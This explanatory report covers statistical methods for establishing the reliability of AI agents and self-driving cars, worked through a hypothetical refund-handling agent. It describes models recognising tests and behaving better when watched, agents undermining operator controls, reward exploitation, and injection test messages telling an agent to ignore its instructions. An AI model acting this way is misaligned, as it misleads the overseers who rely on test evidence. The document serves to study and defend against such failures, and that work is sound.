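A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. A real fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash, and the test will then require many more miles. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would need to see about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

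*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that the RAND calculation treats the car as a complete unknown. Nobody would put a car on the road without taking many precautions first, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions give. The post still supports doing such calculations, because a claim that fails under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

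Ten years after the RAND report, driverless taxis have produced much of the missing data. Waymo, the driverless taxi company with the longest published record, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It also reported 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

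These figures imply that people would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and that Waymo's cars had about 185. By Kalra and Paddock's method, 185 crashes are enough to estimate the fleet's injury crash rate to within about 14%.

Reductions in serious injuries are harder to measure. Waymo's data hub reported 47 fewer serious-injury crashes up to March 2026 than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 50. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, though even 82% would be a large improvement.

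The fleet's 270 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but Waymo's update doesn't count deaths separately, so it doesn't show whether the fleet has met RAND's condition. The fleet is now large enough to test that condition in a reasonable time. It added about 49 million miles in three months, and at that pace it would cover another 275 million in less than a year and a half. Covering the 8.8 billion miles would take about 45 years.

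The numbers come from Waymo itself, though Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer-reviewed and that federal safety authorities also receive the crash data. Waymo could collect these numbers only by carrying passengers, so they don't refute Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about proving safety before release.

### Running the same test sixty times

The rule of three depends on several assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies similar limits for multi-step agents, warns that audits don't test such assumptions and that the results can change substantially when the assumptions don't hold.

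Independence is the easiest to get wrong. A shop with 500 test requests might run them 60 times each and claim 30,000 trials, but it needs 30,000 different requests. Suppose one real request in 500 involves a gift card, and the agent gets every one of these wrong. A random set of 500 requests has a 37% chance of containing no gift cards. If it contains none, all 30,000 runs would be clean, yet the agent would fail 20 times a day.

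When AI developers report zero failures, the figure often isn't a count of independent trials either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on difficulty. Some reports gave no total. A reported "0%" might also not mean zero failures, since 2 failures in 500 round to 0%. The paper selected results because they were zero or near zero, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

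### The cases that customers bring

The test requests must also come from the shop's *operational profile*, the mix of cases the agent will meet in use, with the frequency of each. If wᵢ is the share of requests of type i and fᵢ is the agent's failure rate on them, its overall failure rate is

p = Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ

Suppose the agent never fails on honest requests but pays one fraudster in 200. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, it fails once in 20,000 requests, which is half the failure rate the shop allows. Then more fraudsters learn that the agent sometimes pays, and fraud rises to 5% of requests. The agent now fails once in 4,000 requests, or two or three times a day, even though it hasn't changed.

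Littlewood and Strigini gave the same warning about ordinary software. They noted that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that engineers had no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers depends heavily on where the people are driving. Waymo's cars have about 69 injury crashes per 100 million miles. The company's figures imply that people would have had about 380 in the same cities, while RAND's national figure is 77 reported injuries. So the fleet looks more than five times as safe as local drivers but only slightly safer than the national average, though the national figure counts injuries rather than crashes. The comparison with local drivers is fairer, but it doesn't tell us how the cars would do elsewhere. Analysts cited by Quartz have pointed out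 that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

### Repairs and missed failures

Suppose the agent makes its first mistake on request 20,000. The shop rewrites the agent's instructions, checks that it now gets that request right, and continues to request 30,000 without another mistake. The shop can't count the first 20,000 requests as evidence about the new agent, because they tested a different one. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that a faulty repair could make a system worse by any amount. They see running the new version for a long time without a failure as the only way to gain confidence in a repair.

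Finding and fixing faults improves reliability quickly at first, because the common faults show up early, but further improvement takes much more testing. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, but total testing time had to rise nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

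When an AI supplier updates its model, the earlier test results may not apply to the new version. Strictly, the shop should repeat all 30,000 trials after every update. It may have good reasons to think that a small update changed little, but if it skips the retest, it is relying on those reasons instead of the trials.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who read that a drug caused no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, as well as how many patients took it and for how long. If checkers notice a share d of the agent's failures, the limit becomes

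p ≈ 3/(nd)

Checkers who notice half the failures therefore need 60,000 clean requests instead of 30,000. If the shop relies on complaints, d will differ between kinds of failure, because customers wrongly denied a refund will probably write in, but fraudsters who got one will not.

An automatic grader can also report failures that didn't happen. If it wrongly fails one correct decision in 1,000, it will report about 30 failures in 30,000 requests from a perfect agent. These false alarms are less of a problem than missed failures, because a person can recheck 30 cases in an afternoon but would have to go through all the rest to find the failures that the grader missed.

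### A model that recognises a test

Unlike aircraft software, an AI model might behave better when engineers are watching it. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run.

The effect of test recognition depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose the refund agent recognises 20.6% of its test requests and behaves perfectly on those, even if it would have failed with real customers. If it recognises them at random, 30,000 trials without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 23,800 unrecognised ones, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 to 1.26 in 10,000. The shop could bring the limit back to 1 in 10,000 by testing about 8,000 more requests.

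But a model probably recognises some kinds of test more easily than others. Staged fraud attempts probably look more like tests than ordinary returns do, so the agent may recognise most of the tests where the shop most wants to see its normal behaviour. More requests of the same kind wouldn't help. If the agent recognised every staged fraud, even a million trials without a failure wouldn't show how it treats real fraudsters.

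Testers also can't easily measure how often a model recognises a test, or whether that changes its behaviour. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing it down. To check whether recognition affects behaviour, they can compare failure rates in runs with and without such remarks. If failures are so rare that the test finds none, this comparison can't show a difference.

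### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that records only passes and failures leaves out some useful information. An agent may answer two requests correctly today, even though it would get one wrong once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures in a much larger number of requests. For each test request, they measure the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and the danger comes largely from the few highest ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

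−ln(−ln Q(n)) ≈ a + b ln n

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives reason to expect such a straight line. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the line.

In practice, each tenfold increase in n shrinks −ln Q by the same factor. Suppose one test request in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of causing a wrong refund, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Then −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n reduce it to 5.2 and then 3.9, so Q(100,000) is about 2%. The shop would predict from 1,000 test requests that the riskiest request in the next ten days has about a 2% chance of causing a wrong refund.

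Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and model, it was that accurate 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities rather than only the highest ones.

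A factor of ten is a wide margin for a shop, which would plan differently for one wrong refund a week than for ten. Even so, an estimate that rough is much more useful than a test with no failures. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence because that is quick to calculate, but a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would have more than a 50% chance of success.

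The forecast may be wrong if deployment requests differ from the test requests. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source, and they note that real adversaries adapt to the model. They also never forecast for more than a thousand times as many requests as they tested. The line is fitted to only ten data points, so one unusual test request can shift it.

Some faults give no near misses. If the agent pays twice only when the bank is slow to confirm, and no test request involves a slow confirmation, every elicitation probability for a double payment is zero and there is no line to extend. The method suits failures that become gradually more likely from one request to the next, such as a model being persuaded to give up a secret.

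### Making rare failures common

Forecasts of this kind need accurate values for very small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a question that gets a harmless answer in one test can still get a harmful one in repeated tests. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers let its word choice vary and asked each question 10,000 times, 74% of the questions got a harmful answer at least once.

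Asking everything 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues make harmful answers more common and then correct for it. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If x₁ to xₖ are the sampled answers, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P_original(xᵢ)/P_unsafe(xᵢ)

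where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. This is called importance sampling. For example, suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers a tenth of the time, and each of these is 1,000 times less likely from the original. Out of 500 samples, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000 of an answer. The estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. If the researchers had taken the 500 samples from the original model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers at all.

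The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also showed that a harmless rewording of a question can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another. The tester needs access to the model's internals. A shop that rents a commercial model doesn't have that access, so it would have to rely on the supplier to run the test.

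Even companies with large numbers of realistic requests have difficulty estimating how often rare failures occur. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how often its models misbehave, but the simulation becomes less informative as the behaviour gets rarer. The paper proposes a method that searches for requests that make a model use extreme amounts of computing, then estimates how often ordinary requests would do so. The method worked on ten open models and two leading commercial ones without access to their internals, but only for this kind of failure.

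### How bad is one failure?

A rate of one failure in 10,000 may be far too high for the shop or far lower than it needs. If a failure means that the agent passes an easy request to a clerk at a cost of $5, the shop could tolerate one in 20, and 60 requests without a failure would be enough to rule out a higher rate. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar allowance for surgical robots. Human surgeons make mistakes too, so a moderately dependable robot might already reduce the risk to patients.

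Rare, expensive failures need much more testing. If pₖ is the rate of failures of kind k and hₖ is the harm each one does, the expected harm per request is

Σₖ pₖhₖ

After 30,000 clean requests, the shop can be fairly confident that it will have at most one failure a day, which would cost at most $40 at $40 per wrong refund. But suppose the agent could also clear its backlog by refunding everyone, at a cost of $1 million. The same clean test only shows that this happens less than once a day. To keep the expected loss from it below $40 a day, it would have to happen less than once in 250 million requests. Showing that with the same confidence would take 750 million clean trials, about 205 years of the shop's requests.

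The shop can do more about this by limiting the damage than by testing. If it normally pays out $17,000 an hour, an ordinary program outside the model could stop all payments once they reach $25,000 in an hour and call a clerk. The worst loss would fall from $1 million to $25,000, and the number of clean requests needed would fall by the same factor of 40, to about five years' worth, which is still too long to wait. The calculation also assumes that the cap works, but a cap is a few lines of code that a programmer can read and test in an afternoon.

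## Which evaluation designs assess reliability in real conditions?

The refund shop has a candidate agent, a year of saved requests, and clerks who can check the agent's decisions. The shop can learn a lot before any customer depends on the agent, and more by then letting it handle a few customers' requests. Tests on saved requests should come first, because a mistake there doesn't deprive anyone of a refund. All sample sizes, limits and prices in the shop's plan are illustrative.

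### What counts as a failure?

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt reliability engineering methods to AI. They argue that a reliability claim is valid only if somebody has defined failure, specified the operating conditions and documented the evidence. The evidence applies only to the configuration tested, so testers have to repeat the affected tests after any change to it.

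The shop's agent will handle refunds on clothes that cost up to $200, for customers who write in English. It can look up orders and send payments, but it can't edit accounts. The shop sets these limits:

| Failure | Most the shop will accept (illustrative) | Consequence at 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a simple request to a clerk | 1 in 20 | $2,500 a day in clerks' time |
| Wrong refund or wrong refusal | 1 in 200 | 50 a day, at about $40 each |
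| Paying twice, or revealing another customer's data | 1 in 10,000 | One a day |
| Refunding everybody | $25,000 in any hour | A program outside the model stops payments |

The shop then lists the ways the agent could fail, with the likely causes of each, the signs that would reveal it, and a control. Engineers call this a failure mode and effects analysis. Pan and colleagues look for failures at four levels:

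- A component fails, for example when the model misreads the returns policy.
- The agent's cycle of checking and acting fails, as when it pays again without finding out whether the first payment went through.
- The agent breaks limits on its conduct, perhaps by opening the records of a customer who hasn't written in.
- Several agents fail together, or the people overseeing them do.

The last level matters if the shop wants a second agent to approve the first one's payments. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Suppose each agent misses one bad claim in 100. If their errors are independent, only one bad claim in 10,000 gets past both, but if the second agent misses half of the bad claims that the first missed, one in 200 does.

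Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. This rule is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model may write its reasoning after choosing its answer. They also count it as a success when a system detects that it can't support a conclusion and refers the case to a human. That is sensible for hard cases, but an agent could score well by passing every case to a clerk, so the shop also needs its limit of 1 in 20.

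This planning takes a few days of staff time. It can't show how often anything will go wrong, but it determines which failures the later tests cover. A plan that listed only wrong payments would miss a failure like that of Air Canada's chatbot, which gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, leading to a dispute that reached a tribunal in British Columbia.

### How might a benchmark mislead?

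The shop probably chose its candidate partly on published scores. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to judge how far to trust such scores. Its method, BenchRisk, rates benchmarks rather than models. The researchers read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it for a real decision, along with 196 steps benchmark makers could take to reduce these risks.

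Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, and starts with a likelihood of 1, the worst case. Each preventive step removes a share of the severity, the likelihood or both. If step *i* removes the shares sᵢ and lᵢ, then

remaining risk = severity × Πᵢ (1 − sᵢ)(1 − lᵢ)

McGregor and colleagues give a benchmark points for each risk its makers reduce, equal to the original risk minus the remaining risk. For example, developers can tune their models to a benchmark if they can run it as often as they like. McGregor and colleagues give this problem a severity of 0.8. Restricting test runs cuts its likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gets 0.56 points. They add up the points in each of five dimensions and rescale each total so that 100 means the makers have dealt with every known risk.

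The table shows results for a safety benchmark (AILuminate), a set of hidden puzzles (ARC-AGI-Private) and two widely used sets of exam-style questions (GPQA and MMLU).

| | AILuminate | ARC-AGI-Private | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity (does the score keep its meaning?) | 75 | 52 | 5 | 11 |
| Correctness (is it free of bias?) | 77 | 76 | 70 | 36 |
| Comprehensiveness (does it cover the stated use?) | 51 | 44 | 42 | 50 |
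| Consistency (is the random error small?) | 81 | 62 | 36 | 62 |
| Intelligibility (will users understand it?) | 86 | 69 | 60 | 39 |

All 26 benchmarks carried a significant risk in at least one dimension. Most did badly on longevity, mainly because academic researchers publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, and model developers can then train on them. For 16 benchmarks, the makers had done nothing about the risk of defining the task too broadly to cover it properly.

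The ratings are expert judgements. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 steps, which is moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53). AILuminate, which has the highest average, shares an author with BenchRisk. McGregor and colleagues expect benchmark makers to score their own work in future, and won't require evidence from them. They argue that insiders know more about a benchmark than outsiders, which is true, but insiders also have more reason to score it generously.

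The shop should look at a benchmark's lowest BenchRisk rating as well as its average. GPQA does well on correctness, but its longevity rating of 5 means a new model's high score may partly reflect leaked questions. Checking these ratings takes an afternoon and may keep the shop from buying an agent because it scored well on a leaked test. A benchmark with a perfect BenchRisk score could still be irrelevant to refunds.

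### Old requests, new answers

For its own test, the shop picks 2,000 clothing requests at random from the past three months. A senior clerk works out the right decision for each, because the original clerk may have made a mistake. At $5 per request, this costs $10,000. If the agent gets at most four wrong, the shop can be 95% confident that its error rate on such requests is below 1 in 200.

A random sample contains few of the rare cases. If one request in 500 involves a gift card, the sample will include only about four. The shop therefore adds 300 gift-card requests and 300 suspected frauds, for another $3,000, and weights the results by how often each kind occurs. Suppose the agent gets 30 of the 300 gift-card requests wrong. That 10% error rate is high, but the shop gets only 20 such requests a day, so the agent would make about two mistakes a day. Clerks could handle all 20 for $100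 a day.

The shop should keep these requests away from anyone who adjusts the agent's instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar precaution. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST has started a testbed programme that evaluates models on sequestered data.

Saved requests also contain the answers to whatever the clerk thought to ask, so the agent gets facts it might never have asked for. Penda's reviewers avoided this problem because AI Consult worked from notes a clinician had already written.

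The agent then answers 200 of the requests eight times each. This costs $160 at 10 cents a run, and a program can compare the agent's decisions with the senior clerk's. The repeats show whether the agent fails on the same requests every time, as system A did, or unpredictably, as system B did.

### Can a test of skills predict new tasks?

The shop has no test cases for furniture, which it may later want the agent to handle. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) argues that psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, can help with unfamiliar tasks. The paper is about medical AI and proposes measuring *constructs*, the underlying abilities and traits that explain many related behaviours. To measure empathy, for instance, testers could have a chatbot talk to an actor playing someone with tragic news.

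Researchers can also look for constructs in existing results by checking which scores rise and fall together. Sun and colleagues cite a study by Burnell and others in which three factors, representing reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, accounted for 82% of the variance in language models' performance on 27 cognitive tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that testers can predict a model's performance on any task that draws on the same abilities, including untested ones.

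They also recommend item response theory, which gives a prediction for a single case. In a common version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the case, and a says how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. If θ is 2 and a is 1.5, the system has a 99% chance of getting a case of difficulty −1 right and a 68% chance at difficulty 1.5. Sun and colleagues would accept an answer when the model predicts a clear success, reject it when the model predicts a failure, and ask a human about the borderline cases.

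The claim about new tasks goes beyond the evidence, because the 82% describes tasks that were already in the analysis. Testing the prediction would require leaving some tasks out, predicting the models' results on them and comparing those predictions with the actual results. Sun and colleagues report no such test. They also warn that constructs developed for people may not fit AI.

Even a good prediction of this kind could miss the shop's worst faults, because a double payment after a slow bank confirmation has little to do with how hard the request is. A skills test might help the shop decide which task to try next, but the shop would still have to collect furniture requests before letting the agent pay for a sofa. Role play with human raters also costs far more than an automatic test.

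### Breaking the tools on purpose

Ordinary requests rarely include the conditions that cause the worst failures. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on those conditions. A tester can corrupt the inputs, disrupt the environment (for example, by making a tool fail), or run many more tasks than normal use would.

The shop builds a copy of its payment system in which the bank always confirms late, and runs 200 refunds through it. Suppose the agent pays twice in 30 of them. The shop's payment log shows that one real confirmation in 1,000 comes late, so the agent would pay twice about 1.5 times in 10,000 requests, which is over the limit. A test of 2,000 requests with delays at their natural rate would have had a 74% chance of missing the fault. The 200 runs alone couldn't show how often customers would meet the fault, because that estimate also required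 the rate of late confirmations from the log.

The shop can now add a few lines of code to block a second payment on the same order, then repeat the test. The shop also tries reworded requests, renamed tools, and messages that tell the agent to ignore its instructions. All this might take a programmer two weeks. The method's main weakness is that people can inject only the faults they have thought of.

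Pan and colleagues describe a simulator test in which researchers injected errors into three modules of a self-driving car's software, two that detect objects and one that locates the car. Errors in one module caused errors in others, and statistical models that treated the modules as independent fitted the results less well. In separate experiments on AI agents, Tan and others found that reliability depended on the software around the agent as well as on the model. The shop should therefore test with deliberate faults in its own tools, even if the supplier has already tested the model elsewhere.

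### A trial with customers and a silent run

The shop invites 600 customers to join a trial to find out whether they will answer the agent's questions. It randomly assigns half to the agent and half to a clerk. A clerk approves each of the agent's decisions before it takes effect. The shop counts how many refunds it settles within a week without the customer having to write again.

If clerks manage this for about 90% of customers, the trial can measure the difference between the groups to within about five percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large drop like the one in the Oxford study, but not a one-point decline. The approvals cost only $1,500. However, customers who volunteer may be more patient than those who don't.

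In a *silent run*, the agent receives live requests and records what it would do, but only the clerks' decisions take effect. The shop does this for two weeks, covering 140,000 requests. If the agent and the clerks disagree on 3%, a senior clerk reviews those 4,200 cases for $21,000. The senior clerk also reviews 3,000 of the cases in which they agreed, at a cost of $15,000, because both may have made the same mistake. If those 3,000 contain no errors, shared mistakes affect fewer than about one in 1,000 of the cases in which they agreed.

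The silent run shows the agent the current mix of requests, including this month's frauds, without exposing customers to its mistakes. But the agent sees only the clerk's conversation. If it would have asked for a photograph of the torn seam and the clerk didn't, it never gets one. The agent also doesn't issue payments, so the run can't reveal a double payment, and fraudsters can't discover the agent's weaknesses. A silent run is much more informative about a system that reads a completed form than about one that holds conversations.

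### Releasing the agent in stages

The shop now lets the agent's decisions take effect for a randomly chosen share of requests. Each stage lasts ten days.

| Stage (illustrative) | Share of requests | Requests handled | Decisions that clerks check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2,000 | All, before payment |
| 2 | 10% | 10,000 | 2,000 at random, after payment |
| 3 | 50% | 50,000 | 2,000 at random, after payment |

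Before the first stage, the shop writes down how it will respond to each result. If clerks find four or fewer errors in the 2,000 checked decisions, the agent moves to the next stage. If they find 5 to 16, the shop repairs the agent and starts the stage again. If they find 17 or more, the shop withdraws it. One double payment or data leak stops the release immediately.

An agent that makes one error in 1,000 requests has a 95% chance of passing each stage and about an 85% chance of passing all three. An agent at the limit of one error in 200 has about a 3% chance of passing any one stage. That chance grows if the shop keeps restarting without a real repair, so the shop should also decide in advance how many restarts to allow.

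A program searches the payment log for double payments across all 62,000 requests. If it finds none and the agent hasn't changed, the rule of three puts the rate below about 1 in 20,000. Clerks read only 6,000 of the decisions for leaks, so finding none would put the leak rate only below about 1 in 2,000. The shop would do better to prevent leaks by giving the agent access only to the records of the customer it is talking to.

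The checks cost $30,000. Mistakes affect real customers, and an agent at the limit would make about 300 mistakes in the last two stages. A release in June also can't show how the agent will perform during the Christmas rush.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from these failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had tended to forget them during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows each run as a whole and can pause it, then restored limited access.

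OpenAI says that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in production. Schultzberg thinks teams should ask whether changes that raise a test score also improve the real outcome, and OpenAI's claim addresses that question, though the company is judging its own model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before wider release.

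### Counting failures after release

Once the agent handles all the clothing refunds, clerks check 100 random decisions a day, at a cost of $500. If the agent's error rate were at the limit of 1 in 200, they would find an average of three or four errors a week. The shop sets an alarm to go off when clerks find eight errors in a week, which would happen by chance in about 3% of weeks at that rate. If an update raised the error rate to 1 in 50, the alarm would have a 97% chance of going off in any given week.

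By the end of that week the agent would have made 1,400 errors and cost the shop about $56,000. If the shop caught the fault within a day, it would lose $8,000, or $4,000 if it could also take back half the payments. Two agents with the same error rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm. Pan and colleagues call the ability to limit such damage *recoverability*. It depends on whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and how quickly. They add it to the four dimensions of Rabanser and colleagues, along with *governability*, which concerns whether people can audit and constrain a system's decisions over time.

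Pan and colleagues recommend that every payment or other external action go through a program the agent can't alter. They also recommend a log that links each failure to the version, tools, severity and repair, so that engineers can check whether a repair worked. The log must also record how much people used the system.

For example, between December 2017 and November 2019, four companies testing self-driving cars in California reported 479 disengagements, in which a test car left autonomous mode.

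| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (may be chance) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (may be chance) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. To estimate the trends, Pan and colleagues assume that a company's expected number of disengagements in month t is

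expected number = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

where β describes how the rate changes over time. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as chance alone would produce under this model. The researchers therefore widened the margin of error on Waymo's trend by a factor of √2, and its apparent improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance. The shop's failures may bunch in the same way if one bank outage causes twenty of them.

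A disengagement is also an imperfect sign of danger, because cautious drivers take over more often and the count misses any hazard that nobody reacts to. Pan and colleagues don't have comparable data for AI agents. They think the field most needs a shared record of both failures and amount of use, since incident reports alone can't give a failure rate.

### Pooling errors across tasks

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of jobs and see too few errors in any of them to notice a pattern. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the capabilities these jobs share, such as summarising or translating. Older medical AI learned one task from one group of patients, so hospitals expected it to get worse as patients changed, and monitored each task separately. A general language model wasn't trained for a particular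 task or population, so its errors may instead depend on factors such as the prompt or the length of the input.

In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from recorded visits and prepare discharge instructions. The model occasionally omits information in each task. When staff pool reports of these omissions, they see that the problem occurs when the input is too long, and they fix all three tasks by shortening it.

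A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this could work. Suppose each of three jobs normally has two errors a week, and this week each has four. Chance alone would produce four or more errors in any one job 14% of the time, but 12 or more across all three only 2% of the time. If instead one job has six errors and the others have their usual two, the total of ten is unremarkable (chance would produce ten or more 8% of the time), but the six errors in one job are suspicious (2%). Staff should therefore look at both the pooled and the separate counts.

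Kellogg and colleagues suggest using other models to screen the outputs cheaply and having people review the ones those models flag. The screening models need checking too, and very risky tasks will probably still need separate monitoring. They also note that a hospital can't easily switch off a failing model if its staff have forgotten how to do the work, so they want professionals to practise regularly without AI. The shop has the same reason to keep some experienced clerks. Kellogg and colleagues have no field results yet.

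*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes warning a human operator when an agent gets an unfamiliar input, then showing the operator what is happening inside the agent. The agent may adapt to the input, so the second step is meant to help the operator tell adaptation from failure. This proposal is also untested, and it would miss the agent's mistakes on familiar inputs.

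### What do the rules require?

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. The article doesn't set a minimum score or a number of test cases. Flehmig and colleagues note that the Act also requires high-risk systems to be monitored once they are on the market but doesn't prescribe a technique.

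According to The National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the shop may never have to comply with Article 15.

In the United States, NIST has published drafts rather than binding requirements. One of them, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), divides test, evaluation, verification and validation into four stages: an organisation states its objectives, designs an evaluation for its own context, takes measurements and questions the resulting evidence. NIST published this draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces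 a separate draft on running benchmarks so that the results are valid, transparent and reproducible.

NIST and two US security agencies have also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent undermines its operator's controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov reports that they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. One is to confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work. The practices are for frontier AI developers, but the shop could make the same check before restarting an agent it has stopped.

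### Making the safety case

By now the shop has a folder of test results, and somebody has to decide whether they are good enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The shop's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
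|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions are rarer than 1 in 200 | Old requests, silent run, three release stages | Seasonal changes and new frauds |
| Double payments are rarer than 1 in 10,000 | Late-confirmation test, search of 62,000 payments | Faults nobody has thought to inject |
| Data leaks are rarer than 1 in 10,000 | Access limits, 6,000 checked decisions | The checks alone support only 1 in 2,000 |
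| The shop can stop a bad failure in time | Spending cap, daily checks, a drill with the off switch | A slow loss that stays below the cap |

This layout shows which evidence supports which claim. The third claim, for instance, depends almost entirely on the access limits, so somebody should test those limits directly.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls a safety case an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges in more capable models, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

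*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, from The Indian Express, describes three kinds of safeguard in OpenAI's proposal. Developers should train models not to misbehave, partly by no longer rewarding them for exploiting flaws in a task. They should contain the models in secure test environments and try to break out of these environments themselves. They should also monitor the models live, with a system that can pause a run and alert a person on call. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block further progress. The guidelines don't cover deployment, so the shop couldn't simply copy them. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

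Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the system to pass. From the start of the silent run to the end of the third stage, the shop pays its clerks up to $1.9 million for work that the agent could have done. A manager under pressure to save that money could define failure narrowly, leave out an unfavorable trial, or decide that the fifth error in 2,000 wasn't really an error. The format may make this bias worse, because the writer starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for evidence to support it.

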